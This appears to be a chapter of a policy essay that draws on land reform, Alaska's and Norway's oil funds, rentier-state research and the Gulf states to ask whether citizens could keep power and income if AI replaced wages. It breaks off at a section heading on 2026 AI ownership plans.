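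Democracies more often tax incomes and pay out the money every year than redistribute assets, so the distribution of wealth stays roughly the same, as *On the Political Economy of Land Reform* (2022) points out. On this evidence, an elected government facing mass unemployment would find it easier to introduce a basic income than to redistribute companies. Elected legislatures in Japan and South Korea did pass land reform laws, which shows that democracies can redistribute assets, but Japan was under occupation and South Korea's landlords were already weak.

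### Mexico's dependent farmers

Between 1914 and 1992, Mexico's government assigned more than half of the country's territory to 3.5 million rural households, according to de Janvry and colleagues (2014). Most belonged to *ejidos*, communities whose members each farmed a plot they couldn't sell or mortgage. Since they couldn't borrow against their land, they relied for credit and supplies on a state run by the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI).

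Ejidos delivered votes to party bosses and helped the PRI stay in power for 71 years, according to a presentation by the economist Elisabeth Sadoulet. *Authoritarian Survival and Poverty Traps* (Albertus, Diaz-Cayeros and colleagues, 2016) found that the government gave out more land in election years and where rural unrest threatened. Support for the PRI also eroded more slowly in states that received more land. Sellars (2026) describes how officials also got away with repeatedly promising land they did not provide.

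The landlords had lost much of their land, but the peasants stayed poor and now depended on officials instead. De Janvry and colleagues link the incomplete property rights to stagnant farming and widespread rural poverty, and Sadoulet notes that municipalities with more ejidos industrialised less.

In 1992 the government changed the law, and from 1993 to 2006 it issued certificates for individual plots. Farmers could now rent out their land or sell it to other members of the community. They could also get full title, which let them sell to anyone or use the land as security for a loan. De Janvry and colleagues found that voters who received certificates moved towards the main pro-market party, although a PRI government had granted the certificates.

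One explanation for the effect on votes is that owning property made people more favourable to markets. Castaneda Dower and Pfutze provide evidence that the certificates also freed people from party officials, by making their existing land rights enforceable by someone outside the community. The certificates gave farmers no new rights to use the land. The effect on votes disappeared once the PRI had lost a municipal election and, with it, the local power to reward and punish. This is good evidence that secure rights can weaken a ruling party's hold. The certificates did less for incomes, if *Procede a failed programme to reduce poverty and inequalities in Mexico* is right about the certification programme.

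### Land given and taken back

Full legal ownership offers little protection if nobody can enforce it against the government. China's Communist Party distributed landlords' fields to peasants between 1950 and 1952, giving them title deeds and a legal right to sell or rent out the land. By the end of 1956, it had moved most of the peasants into collective farms that owned the land and paid members for their labour.

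The American adviser Wolf Ladejinsky, who helped design Japan's reform, wrote in *Agrarian Reform in Asia* (1964) that peasants under communist rule had only an "all-too-brief experience of freeholding" before the state imposed production and delivery quotas. Ladejinsky was a committed opponent of communism, but his account fits what happened in China. Like Chinese peasants, Japanese farmers had title deeds, but they also had competing parties that wanted their votes.

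### From fields to shares

A government that wanted to spread the ownership of automated companies could apply some of this history directly. It would have the best chance while the owners had few political allies, and in that respect a country whose AI companies fund its politicians is more like the Philippines than Taiwan. If it compensated owners with bonds, it would need to watch who bought the bonds, or it might create a new set of dominant owners, as South Korea did. People who received shares would probably vote to protect the reform, which would make it harder to repeal but might also keep a bad government in office.

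Other advantages of land reform would not carry over to shares in automated companies. Tenants already knew how to farm, so they could manage without the landlord from the first day. Shareholders would still need someone to run the company, and that person could gain the kind of power landlords had. Owning land also gave Korean farmers a reason to work harder, but owning shares would not make the machines more productive. Finally, landlords couldn't move their fields abroad, while companies can move much of their capital.

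The new farmers also held the harvest. A family with a hectare of rice could eat some of it, hide some or refuse to sell, and a government that wanted the rest had to send someone to collect it. China's government did collect it, but needed officials in every village to do so. A dividend would be easier to cut off, because a government or a company's directors would only have to stop the payment.

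## What do Alaska and Norway show about owning wealth through the state?

In Alaska and Norway, the public has owned a great deal of capital through a democratic state for decades. Alaska used oil revenue to build a sovereign wealth fund, the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays every resident a yearly dividend. In June 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, cut that dividend roughly in half by changing a figure in the state budget. Norway built a far larger fund from its own oil, but it spends the returns on public services instead of paying residents a dividend.

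### A protected fund and an unprotected dividend

In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Jones and Marinescu (2022) recount how Alaska's legislators quickly spent a windfall of nearly $900 million when oil money began to arrive. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to prevent a repeat. At least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and some related revenue now goes into the Alaska Permanent Fund, and the state may invest this principal but cannot spend it without another amendment.

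The income from the investments has no such protection. The legislature keeps it in a separate account, the earnings reserve, and decides each year how to use it. In 1980 legislators voted to pay a dividend that rose with the number of years a person had lived in Alaska. The US Supreme Court struck this down as unequal treatment, and in 1982 the state paid its first dividends, $1,000 to every eligible resident. Children qualify as well as adults. Residents lose their claim if they leave the state for good, and they can't bequeath it.

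For more than three decades, Alaska used a formula to set the dividend, according to the Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). The state added up the fund's net income over the last five years, took 21 percent of the total and divided half of that equally among residents. If the fund had earned $4 billion a year, the five-year total would be $20 billion. The state would take 21 percent, or $4.2 billion, and divide half of that among residents. With 600,000 people, each would get $3,500. Using five years of income kept one bad year in the markets from wiping out the dividend.

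In 2016 the formula called for about $1.36 billion. Walker reduced this to $696 million, the legislature did not override him, and each resident received $1,022. A state senator and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment let the money go to residents automatically. The court disagreed, ruling that without a further amendment the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs."

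Legislators have argued over the amount ever since. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022, including an energy payment, and $1,312 in 2023, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) and Juneau Empire coverage from 2023. In 2025 the governor proposed about $3,900 and the legislature approved $1,000, which KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) calls the smallest in the state's history when adjusted for inflation. The 2026 dividend is $1,200, including $200 in energy relief, according to the Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). Since 2020, lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years, according to the Juneau Empire.

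The fund itself has done well. It held $91.9 billion at the end of June 2026, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026). About $73.8 billion of this was principal, including gains on investments the fund had not yet sold. The other $18.1 billion was in the earnings reserve, which a simple majority of legislators can spend. The constitution protects the principal from being spent, but not from inflation. The legislature is supposed to offset inflation by moving money from the reserve into the principal. That would have taken about $1.5 billion last year, but the legislature transferred nothing.

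This may soon change, because Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, the governor-elect, wants to amend the constitution's rules for the fund. In *The fiscal amendment*, Keithley (2026), who campaigns for larger dividends, objects that merging the two accounts would secure the government's revenue but leave residents' payments as exposed as before. He wants the amendment to guarantee the dividend too.

Walker, who ran for governor again this year, proposed the opposite. *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program* (Stone, 2026) reports that he would have replaced the dividend with one last payment of $10,000. At a 5 percent discount rate, that would be a fair price for $1,000 a year only if the legislature had about a 4.5 percent chance each year of abolishing the dividend anyway. After the last ten years, that isn't an absurd guess. But the buyout would give nothing to Alaskans born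 later, who would otherwise qualify for the dividend.

### What four decades of dividends have done

Nearly everyone in Alaska gets the dividend, so there is no group within the state to compare recipients with. Jones and Marinescu instead compared Alaska with a weighted average of other states, chosen to match it before the payments began. After they began, the share of people with a job was almost identical in Alaska and the weighted average. The share working part-time was 1.8 percentage points higher in Alaska, an increase of 17 percent.

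Research on lottery winners had implied that payments of this size would lower employment by about 1.7 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu suspect that residents spent enough of the money locally to create jobs that offset this drop, though they could test this only indirectly. The payments were also small compared with the $12,000 a year paid in the OpenResearch trial, which did find a drop in employment. The offset depends on shops hiring people when customers have more to spend, which shops run by machines would not do.

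The effect on poverty is much larger. *A rising tide that lifts all boats* (Berman, 2024) estimates that the dividend has cut the number of Alaskans below the US poverty line by 20 to 40 percent since 1990. Without it, up to 15 percent of children would live in poor families instead of 10 percent. It lowered the poverty rate among rural Indigenous people from 28 percent to under 22 percent. These effects have weakened since 2000 because the payments have not kept up with inflation.

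Yet the dividend lowered the Gini coefficient by only 0.02. An equal payment leaves the dollar gap between any two people unchanged and raises only the average, so the coefficient shrinks by a simple ratio:

*new Gini = old Gini × m/(m + T)*

where *m* is average income and *T* the payment. If the average is $40,000 and the payment $2,000, a Gini coefficient of 0.42 falls to 0.40. A family just under the poverty line can cross it with a payment that barely shows in the distribution as a whole.

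One study, by Kozminski and Baek, found that the dividend increases inequality. They suggest that poorer residents spend the money while richer ones invest it, according to Guettabi's (2019) survey of the research, *What do we know about the effects of the Alaska Permanent Fund*. But Guettabi also cites spending records from users of a personal finance website, where the fifth with the highest incomes spent about 70 cents of each dividend dollar on everyday goods and services and the lowest fifth spent about 10 cents. Berman's estimate is more convincing for the short run, because it comes from adding and subtracting the payment in survey data. Whether the dividend widens gaps in wealth over a lifetime is still unresolved.

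### The dividend and children

Some of the best evidence on children comes from the dividend's year-end eligibility cutoff. A baby born in December qualifies for the next autumn's dividend and receives it at about ten months old, while one born in January waits until about 22 months. Bullinger, Packham and Raissian, in *Effects of Universal and Unconditional Cash Transfers on Child Abuse and Neglect*, used this difference, together with changes in the dividend from year to year. An extra $1,000 early in life made children 1.3 percentage points, or 8 percent, less likely to be reported to protective services by age three. Reports of physical abuse fell by 18 percent. Families who got the extra money moved less often, and their children were more likely to still be living with their mothers.

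Evidence on whether the dividend improves children's health is mixed. Guettabi cites research in which an extra $1,000 raised birth weight by about 18 grams, and by more for babies of less educated mothers. *Estimating the Effect of a Universal Cash Transfer on Birth Outcomes* (Wyndham-Douds and Cowan, 2024) found no meaningful effect on newborns after accounting for how the dividend changes who has children. Another study in Guettabi's survey found that $1,000 lowered the chance of obesity at age three by 4.5 percentage points, but only in families earning between $25,000 and $75,000. The poorest children, who would have to gain the most for relative mobility to rise, did not benefit.

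Parents' use of the money shows a similar pattern. The sociologist Mariana Amorim found that Alaskan parents spend more on their children after the dividend arrives. She told the Juneau Empire that poorer parents often use it to catch up on purchases that richer parents have already made, while richer parents tend to save it or invest it in education. If a couple invested a child's dividend every year, at the historical average of about $1,600 and a return of 5 percent, the child would have about $45,000 at 18. A child whose parents had to spend the same dividends on heating oil would have no savings from them.

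Nobody seems to have measured whether Alaskans who grew up with the dividend changed rank relative to their parents. In 2019, 37 years after the first payment, Guettabi listed the dividend's effect on education among the gaps in the research.

### How far the money would go without wages

Alaska's dividend this year is $1,200, which a full-time worker at $20 an hour earns in a week and a half. It is 8 percent of a $15,000 basic income. Nearly 600,000 people will receive it, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). Paying each of them $15,000 would take about $9 billion a year. At a payout of 5 percent, that would require a fund of $180 billion, about twice the present one. The payments would leave nothing for schools or roads, and the fund now pays for 50 to 60 percent of state operations.

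The dividend looks better when compared with ordinary households' investment income. In 2024, US households in the middle fifth by income averaged about $1,300 in interest, dividends, rent and similar income, and those in the top fifth averaged about $10,200, according to *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response* (Keithley, 2026). An Alaskan family of four receives $4,800 this year. That is more than most American families receive from capital, but it would still leave a family without wages destitute.

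### Norway's fund and who controls it

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global was worth more than 20 trillion kroner (about $2 trillion) at the end of 2025, or roughly $360,000 for each of the country's 5.6 million people. Alaska's fund holds about $153,000 for each person who receives the dividend. Norway taxes oil profits at 78 percent, owns part of many fields directly, and puts its net income from oil and gas into the fund. Alaska's constitution requires the state to save only a quarter of its royalties.

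Each year the Norwegian government withdraws enough from the fund to cover the gap between its spending and its revenue from sources other than oil. Under a rule from 2001, these withdrawals should, over time, match the fund's expected return after inflation. Politicians first estimated that return at 4 percent and lowered the estimate to 3 percent in 2017. A government may withdraw more in a recession and should withdraw less in a boom. The rule is a political agreement that parliament could drop at any time, but governments of the left and right have mostly kept to it.

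Three institutions share control of Norway's fund. Parliament passes the law that governs it and debates its management every year. The finance ministry decides how much risk the fund may take and how to divide the money between shares, bonds and other assets. Norges Bank, the central bank, chooses the investments and votes the shares. This division makes it hard for a minister to steer money towards a favoured company, and the fund can't invest in Norway.

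The fund owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares on average, and it may not hold more than 10 percent of the votes in a listed company. Norges Bank votes at nearly all shareholder meetings and publishes its decisions five days beforehand. In November 2025 it voted against a pay package for Elon Musk worth up to $1 trillion in Tesla shares, but more than three-quarters of the votes cast supported the package. That one of the world's biggest investors could not block a pay deal is a reason to doubt that a public fund would let citizens control large companies.

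Norwegians can have more influence over which companies the fund owns. In 2015 parliament made it sell its shares in companies that depend heavily on coal. An independent ethics council also recommends exclusions, for example over human rights abuses, and Norges Bank decides whether to follow its advice. In August 2025 Norges Bank excluded the American machinery maker Caterpillar and five Israeli banks because of their links to abuses in Gaza and the West Bank. The US State Department objected. That November, parliament suspended such exclusions while a committee reviewed the rules. Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister, had warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in the largest American technology companies, which supply the Israeli government.

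The suspension shows that elected politicians control the fund, but also that ownership can constrain them. A state that depends on the profits of a few technology companies has a reason to avoid quarrelling with them. That reason would be stronger if automation sent most of the world's income to such companies.

### Does the fund explain Norway's mobility?

The fund started too late to explain Norway's lead over the United States in relative mobility. The government made its first deposit in 1996, when the youngest people in the study by Ahrsjö and colleagues, born in 1979, were about 17. Denmark and Sweden also have high mobility, and neither has a comparable fund.

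Much of Norway's mobility is older than its oil industry. Pekkarinen, Salvanes and Sarvimäki (2017), in *The Evolution of Social Mobility*, found that mobility rose substantially between men born in the early 1930s and men born in the early 1940s. The link between fathers' and sons' incomes then held steady for those born after the war. Drillers struck the first big oil field at the end of 1969, when the men born in the early 1940s were well into their twenties. By then unions and employers had been negotiating wages nationally for decades, which kept pay gaps narrow, and the government was extending compulsory schooling from seven years to nine. Both policies may have raised mobility without a sovereign wealth fund, though it is hard to say how much each contributed.

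Oil did increase mobility in one way. *Breaking the Links* (Bütikofer, Dalla-Zuanna and Salvanes, 2018) compared the regions where the industry grew with the rest of the country. Among people who started work early in the boom, those from poor families were more likely to reach the top of their generation's earnings if they lived in the oil regions. The effect lasted long enough to break the link between grandfathers' and grandsons' earnings. Bütikofer and colleagues think the best explanation is that the boom changed how much education paid. Young people moved up because a new industry hired them, which an automated industry would not do however much it earned.

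Norway's fund probably helps mobility now, since it pays for roughly a quarter of a budget that includes free universities and health care. These services would still reach every child if wages disappeared, but they do little about differences in private wealth. *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (Fagereng et al., 2020) used Norwegian tax records and found that richer people earn higher returns, that the differences last for years, and that they pass weakly from parents to children. This gap exists even though Norway has $2 trillion in public wealth. Without wages to offset it, Norwegian families would keep their wealth ranking much as American families would, though the poorest Norwegians would live far better than the poorest Americans.

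### A cheque or a service

A cheque gives voters a reason to defend the fund that pays it, which, according to Guettabi, was one of the arguments for Alaska's dividend. In a 2017 survey that Jones and Marinescu cite, 40 percent of Alaskans said the payments had made a great deal or quite a bit of difference to their lives over the previous five years. The larger dividends in election years suggest that politicians know voters care about the payments. But voters have not stopped the legislature from paying far less than the formula would, and their pressure for larger dividends can also leave less in the reserve. Norway's politicians can save without shrinking anyone's cheque, which may be one reason the spending rule has lasted.

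A budget shortfall also affects people differently in Alaska and Norway. Alaska has no income tax, so cutting the dividend is one of the state's main ways to balance its budget. A $1,000 cut costs a person with an income of $20,000 a year 5 percent of it, and a person with $500,000 only 0.2 percent. An income tax that raised the same sum could take most of it from the richer person. If rich residents have more influence over legislators, legislators will tend to prefer cutting the dividend, and an economy without wages would probably increase that influence. Norway, which taxes incomes heavily, can spread a shortfall according to people's ability to pay.

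A Norwegian has no personal share in the fund, though. She can't use its returns to pay rent, start a business or leave something to her children, and if a government she opposed cut the services she relied on, she could only vote against it. An Alaskan can choose how to use her $1,200, but she can't count on receiving the same amount next year. Neither can sell or borrow against a piece of the capital.

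A larger fund could in principle support the government's budget and pay a basic income, but even Norway's is too small to do both. Withdrawing 3 percent a year provides almost $11,000 per person. Paying that out in cash would cover about 70 percent of a $15,000 basic income, but the government would then have to find a quarter of its budget elsewhere just as it lost the taxes on wages.

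## Does a state that lives on rents stay answerable to its citizens?

Norway and Alaska held competitive elections before they had oil money. Most of the big oil exporters in the Middle East had never been democracies, and political scientists have argued for decades about whether oil helped keep them undemocratic. The dispute matters for any plan to replace wages with state payments, because a government funded by the profits of machines, whether through taxes or ownership, would need its citizens' money about as little as Kuwait's government does.

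### A government that needs no taxes

In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy described Iran as a rentier state, meaning one that receives large payments from foreigners for a resource such as oil. His main political point, as Smith and Waldner recount in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, was that such a government can grow without taxing its citizens, so it depends on them less and has more money to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Later writers reversed a slogan of the American Revolution and summarized this as "no representation without taxation".

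Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, made the definition stricter by requiring that rents dominate the economy, that they come from abroad, that only a few people help to produce them, and that the government be the main recipient. In the Arab oil states of the time, 2 to 3 percent of the labour force produced and distributed the oil that made up 60 to 80 percent of GDP. An automated economy would need similarly few workers. But Beblawi thought that rents earned at home create a powerful class of owners but not necessarily a rentier state, so a country that taxed its own AI companies would fit his definition less well than one that owned them and sold their services abroad.

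The weakest part of the theory is its claim that taxation leads to democracy. Kings in early modern England and France had to bargain with the people they taxed, but the political scientist John Waterbury found little sign of such bargains in the Middle East. Heavy taxes there had provoked revolts, especially in the countryside, but not demands for elected government.

### Does oil prevent democracy?

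Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the idea with data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He predicted each country's score on a ten-point democracy scale from its fuel exports as a share of GDP five years earlier, allowing for income, religion, region and the country's previous score. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, and one that relied on them as heavily as Kuwait or Nigeria did in the mid-1990s would score about 1.5 points lower for that reason alone. Exports of food and other farm products, which employ many people and bring the state little rent, had no such effect.

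Ross also tested possible reasons for oil's estimated effect on democracy. Countries that raised more of their revenue from taxes on incomes, profits and sales were more democratic, as the theory predicts. But controlling for those taxes shrank the effect of oil by only 17 percent, and the link between taxes and democracy faded within two or three years. Controlling for military spending shrank the effect by 6 percent, so most of it remained unexplained.

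Comparisons between countries can also mislead. Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, and some of those differences could explain why it has a king who rules. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) therefore compared each country with itself over time, using records going back to 1800. If the theory were right, Venezuela should have become less democratic as it came to rely more on oil. Among 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, eight followed that pattern and 19 followed the opposite one. Ross had already reported in a footnote that his own result disappeared when he used a similar method.

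Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that two centuries of data hid a change in who received the money. Until the late 1960s a handful of Western companies took most of the rents from oil outside the West. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. Andersen and Ross reran Haber and Menaldo's model with one addition:

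*democracy = a + b × oil + c × (oil after 1980) + other factors*

The effect of oil is *b* before 1980 and *b + c* afterwards. The estimate of *c* was negative, and the total effect was clearly negative when the break was set at 1982 or later. Simple counts support this. Countries with and without oil became democratic at almost exactly the same rate between 1940 and 1980, but after 1980 those without it did so more than twice as often. Oil states became slightly freer while most of the world became much freer, so an oil state compared only with its own past could look unharmed.

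This is a good reply, but the effect is modest. Andersen and Ross themselves estimate that oil explains about 3 percent of the changes in democracy within oil-producing countries after 1984. Smith and Waldner doubt that even this is a general pattern. Latin American producers became democracies after the early 1980s, and most of the evidence for an oil curse comes from the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Those monarchies may be a special case, because oil helped tiny sheikhdoms survive as independent countries, while larger neighbours absorbed similar places without oil, which are therefore missing from the comparison.

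Some of the best evidence comes from countries whose oil was running out. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 of them from ten years before production peaked to twenty years after. Before the peak, their democracy scores moved in line with those of other producers. Fifteen years after it, they were about 9 points higher on a 100-point scale than that trend would predict. Government revenue fell, protests for democracy became more common and elections became more competitive. Religion and colonial history are unlikely to explain the timing, because they don't change when oil production starts to decline.

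Oil seems mainly to help existing autocrats stay in power. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, find substantial evidence for this but no consensus on whether oil harms democracy in general. This is mildly reassuring for countries that are already democratic, but the governments in all of these studies still needed people to work, fight and run the ministries.

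### How Kuwait shares its oil money

Kuwait's ruler began sharing oil revenue in the early 1950s. According to Beblawi, the ruler bought land from prominent families at prices that had little to do with its market value, to give them a stake in the new state. Ordinary citizens got government jobs and free or very cheap schools and health care. About 84 percent of Kuwaitis with jobs now work for the government, which pays 41 percent more than private employers, according to Argaam's *Evaluating the Fiscal Impact of Public Sector Compensation in Kuwait*. Beblawi wrote that civil servants in the oil states usually saw their main duty as being in the office during working hours. A job like that is close to a basic income, so going on strike would put little pressure on the government.

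The Kuwaiti state takes little from its citizens in return. In 2024-25 it spent 23.1 billion dinars, including 9.6 billion on salaries, and collected about 0.6 billion in taxes and fees (Al Majalla, *Kuwait's budget deficit shrinks without public spending cuts*). For 2026-27 it has budgeted 3.9 billion dinars ($12.7 billion) for subsidies, mainly for energy but also for needs such as housing and education (The Times Kuwait, *Kuwait allocates 3.9 bln dinars for subsidies in 2026-27 fiscal year*). Kuwait also has one of the world's oldest sovereign wealth funds, which saves for future generations and pays citizens no dividend.

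Kuwait has tried handing out shares too. During a stock market boom, the government reserved some shares in each new public company for every citizen. Many people sold their rights to these shares to speculators, with their citizenship certificates as proof, much as Russians later sold their vouchers.

Saudi Arabia relied more on personal favours. Beblawi describes how, starting before the country had oil, its kings gave land to relatives, ministers and anyone else they wished to reward. The government itself was often the biggest and most generous buyer of that land. The kings also gave out large state contracts as gifts.

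Foreigners, who make up about two-thirds of Kuwait's population, have no claim to most of this. The law reserved many trades for citizens, so a foreigner who wanted to open a workshop had to find a Kuwaiti sponsor and pay him part of the takings. Citizenship was therefore an asset that produced income without work, and nearly everyone who had it got it from their parents. The government can also take it away, and has revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people since 2024.

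There seem to be no estimates of persistence among Kuwaiti citizens comparable with those for Norway or the United States. Public jobs probably lift the children of poor families well above poverty. The top may be harder to reach, because many of the largest fortunes came from exclusive rights to sell foreign goods. One family imported General Motors cars and another Toyotas. A father can leave his son a dealership, unlike a ministry post, which officially can't be inherited.

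Falling revenue has not yet hurt Kuwait's citizens much. The country's draft budget for 2026-27 forecast a 16.3 percent drop in oil revenue and a 6.2 percent rise in spending, leaving a deficit of 9.8 billion dinars, Taha, Alaa El-Din and Al Gebaly reported. Salaries and subsidies made up 76 percent of the spending. The budget assumed an oil price of $57 a barrel but would have needed $90.50 to balance, according to Arab News' *Kuwait forecasts 54.7% rise in fiscal deficit as oil revenues weaken*.

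Kuwait's government turned first to lenders and foreign companies. In 2025 it extended a 15 percent profits tax to all large multinationals and gave itself the power to borrow for the first time in almost a decade (International Monetary Fund [IMF], 2025). The IMF (2026) wants a 5 percent sales tax, a cap on public hiring and higher energy prices, all of which citizens would feel. The emir had suspended parliament in May 2024 for up to four years. Kuwaitis kept their salaries but could no longer elect a parliament, so no elected body voted on the borrowing law.

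### Why some rulers share and others don't

An emir without a parliament could in principle keep the money. *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays on AI and political power by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, quotes a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received a little over $8,000 per person a year in resource rents, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths were still at 109 per thousand, and most people lived in abject poverty while the president's circle took the oil money.

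*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxing AI use, is therefore wrong to list Oman among the rentier states where most citizens live in abject poverty. Its broader claim, that such states have no reason to look after their people, doesn't fit Oman or Kuwait either. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's Sultan Qaboos came to power in 1970 during an armed rebellion.

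### Iran's monthly payment

Iran comes closer to a basic income than any Gulf monarchy. In December 2010 its government sharply raised the prices of fuel, electricity and bread, which it had long kept far below cost. It used the savings to pay nearly every household 455,000 rials (then about $45) a month for each member. That was 28 percent of the median household's income per person and 56 percent for a family with half that income, though the family also had to pay more for bread and heating.

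*Cash Transfers and Labor Supply* (2018), by Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei, followed the same households through national surveys and found no sign that the payments made people work less. Women and self-employed men may have worked slightly more. Salehi-Isfahani's other research found that poverty and inequality fell at first, especially in the countryside. Few governments have made an equal payment this large relative to people's incomes.

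The gains faded because the government left the payment at 455,000 rials while prices rose. At 20 percent inflation, roughly Iran's average in the 2010s, a fixed payment loses half its value in less than four years and five-sixths of it in ten. The higher energy prices had never raised enough money to pay for the transfers, so the government had good reason to let inflation shrink them, which it could do without a vote to abolish them. Most households began to receive a second payment when petrol prices rose in November 2019, but the original one stayed at 455,000 rials until 2022, when the government cut subsidies on imported food.

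Many Iranians protested against the 2019 rise in petrol prices, and security forces killed hundreds of them. Mahdavy had written about an earlier Iranian government, but the government in 2019 also had oil money to pay people and to repress them.

### The same argument about AI

Drago and Laine expect AI to put every government in the position of an oil state. They argue that powerful organisations take care of people either because those people bring in money through taxes and profits or because they can threaten the organisation's hold on power. A government builds schools partly because educated workers pay more tax. If AI companies supplied the revenue, schools would add nothing to it. Parents might still want human teachers, but someone would have to fund the salaries.

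Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse and think it would be stronger than the oil curse. Oil states still need people to run the wells, the ministries and the army, and they have a reason to educate their citizens because the oil will run out, while AI won't. If Andersen and colleagues are right that falling oil revenue opens the way to democracy, citizens of an AI state could not count on reaching it that way.

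Some of the evidence in the essays is weaker than the argument. Drago and Laine open their account of the resource curse with the Democratic Republic of Congo, where most people are extremely poor despite $24 trillion worth of untapped minerals. But untapped minerals give a government no revenue, and decades of war explain much of the poverty. The essays' discussion of Oman is stronger. Drago and Laine accept that fear of revolt can make an autocrat generous, but note that he can stop once the danger has passed. They also expect AI surveillance and cheap armed drones to make revolt nearly hopeless.

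*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone is greedy or wants power. It argues that states have served their citizens tolerably well partly because they could not function without them. Even a dictator needs policemen, who have families and can refuse to shoot. Officials can delay an order they think is wrong. Governments would replace these people with AI for ordinary reasons, such as saving money or keeping up with a rival's army, and each replacement would remove someone who could have refused or delayed an order. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly rely on AI systems to draft laws and interpret existing ones.

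### Would voters still get paid if nobody needed them?

Trammell and Ho think this view may be too fatalistic. They point out that nearly every rich country pays large sums to people whose labour has little market value, including the old, the disabled and the destitute, and they see no reason why this must stop. A rich person who cheats on his taxes today faces courts and inspectors funded by other taxpayers, who pay because they would face the same treatment. This arrangement doesn't require the people who receive the money to work.

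Pensioners are a weak test of the argument, because most of them worked and paid taxes for decades, and the workers who support them expect to grow old too. People disabled from birth are a better test. Many have never held a job, paid income tax or served in an army, and rich democracies support them anyway. But they are a small group, and taxpayers are partly insuring themselves, because any family might have a disabled child. The owner of a thousand data centres would have less reason to think she might need a basic income.

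The number of people receiving payments would help keep the state answerable. If most wages disappeared, nearly every voter would live on the payments, and a party that promised to cut them would lose almost everyone's vote. Pensions are hard to cut today for much the same reason. Alaska cut its dividend even though nearly every resident received it, but most Alaskans had other income and some wanted the money for schools.

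The larger doubt is whether votes would still decide who governs. A president who loses an election and refuses to leave needs the cooperation of soldiers, police and tax officials, any of whom can refuse. Machines would obey whoever controlled them. If that is right, losing human soldiers and officials would threaten a basic income more than losing human taxpayers, and a country that automated its factories would have good reason to keep people in its army and tax office. Keeping them would not be enough by itself. Kuwait's soldiers and civil servants are human, and the state employs most working citizens, yet the emir suspended parliament.

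### When the state owns the machines

Public ownership could make the problem worse. A government that taxes private AI companies needs their owners' cooperation, since they can hide profits or move abroad, but a government that owns the companies doesn't. Andersen and Ross found that oil started to hold back democracy when governments took the profits from foreign companies, which supports this worry.

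But the owners would be the people whose cooperation the taxing government needs. If taxation brings representation, only the owners would gain it. Beblawi expected a small group that controlled a country's rents either to take political power or to lose the rents to the people who already held power. Private ownership would protect ordinary citizens only if there were many owners who competed with one another and could not agree on what to ask of the government.

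A public fund is safer if no single person can spend it. Norway splits control between parliament, a ministry and the central bank, whereas a Gulf ruler can usually appoint everyone involved. Control has to be divided before the money arrives, because a government that already lives on the fund has little reason to accept new limits. *Position* similarly argues that governments should pass taxes on AI while they still depend on their citizens.

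### Paying out the rents and taxing some of them back

Some economists have proposed ways to make oil states depend on their citizens. In 2004 Nancy Birdsall and Arvind Subramanian suggested that Iraq should distribute oil revenue directly to its people. Todd Moss of the Center for Global Development later developed a general version called "oil to cash", in which the state pays the money out equally and taxes part of it back as ordinary income.

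Suppose a government receives $20,000 in rents per citizen and needs $8,000 of it for public services. It could keep the $8,000 and pay out $12,000, or it could pay out $20,000 and collect a 40 percent tax. Citizens end up with $12,000 either way. Under the second plan, people see $8,000 leave their accounts each year and may ask what they got for it. If the tax needs a yearly vote, a deadlock in parliament leaves citizens with the full $20,000 and the government without the $8,000 it needs. In Alaska, residents get no payment unless the legislature acts, so a deadlock leaves the money with the state.

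It is unclear how much this would achieve. In Ross's data the link between taxes and democracy faded quickly, and people may not think of the taxed money as their own if they never worked for it. The government could also deduct the $8,000 before paying anyone, and would then need no more cooperation from citizens than it does now. Citizens would have leverage only if the full $20,000 reached them first, through an institution the government did not run.

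Even then, the government would have chosen to depend on its citizens and could change its mind. Ross cites research on Jordan, where a fall in foreign aid and remittances led to greater pressure for political representation in the 1980s. Jordan's government could not replace the income it had lost, but a government that paid out its own rents could respond to a tax revolt by stopping the payments and keeping all the rents. This would be harder if citizens owned the shares that produced the rents, because the government would have to confiscate the shares openly and find enough willing people, or machines, to carry out the order.

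## Who would control the capital under the AI ownership plans of 2026?

Most American plans in 2026 for sharing AI wealth would not give citizens shares of their own. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a government fund to take half of every large AI company. OpenAI has proposed a public fund and discussed giving the government 5 percent of its shares. President Trump has talked about voluntary stakes, and Anthropic has put 5 percent of its shares into a fund it controls. The exception is the Trump Accounts, the federal investment accounts for children, because each account belongs to the child.

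### Where the shares would come from

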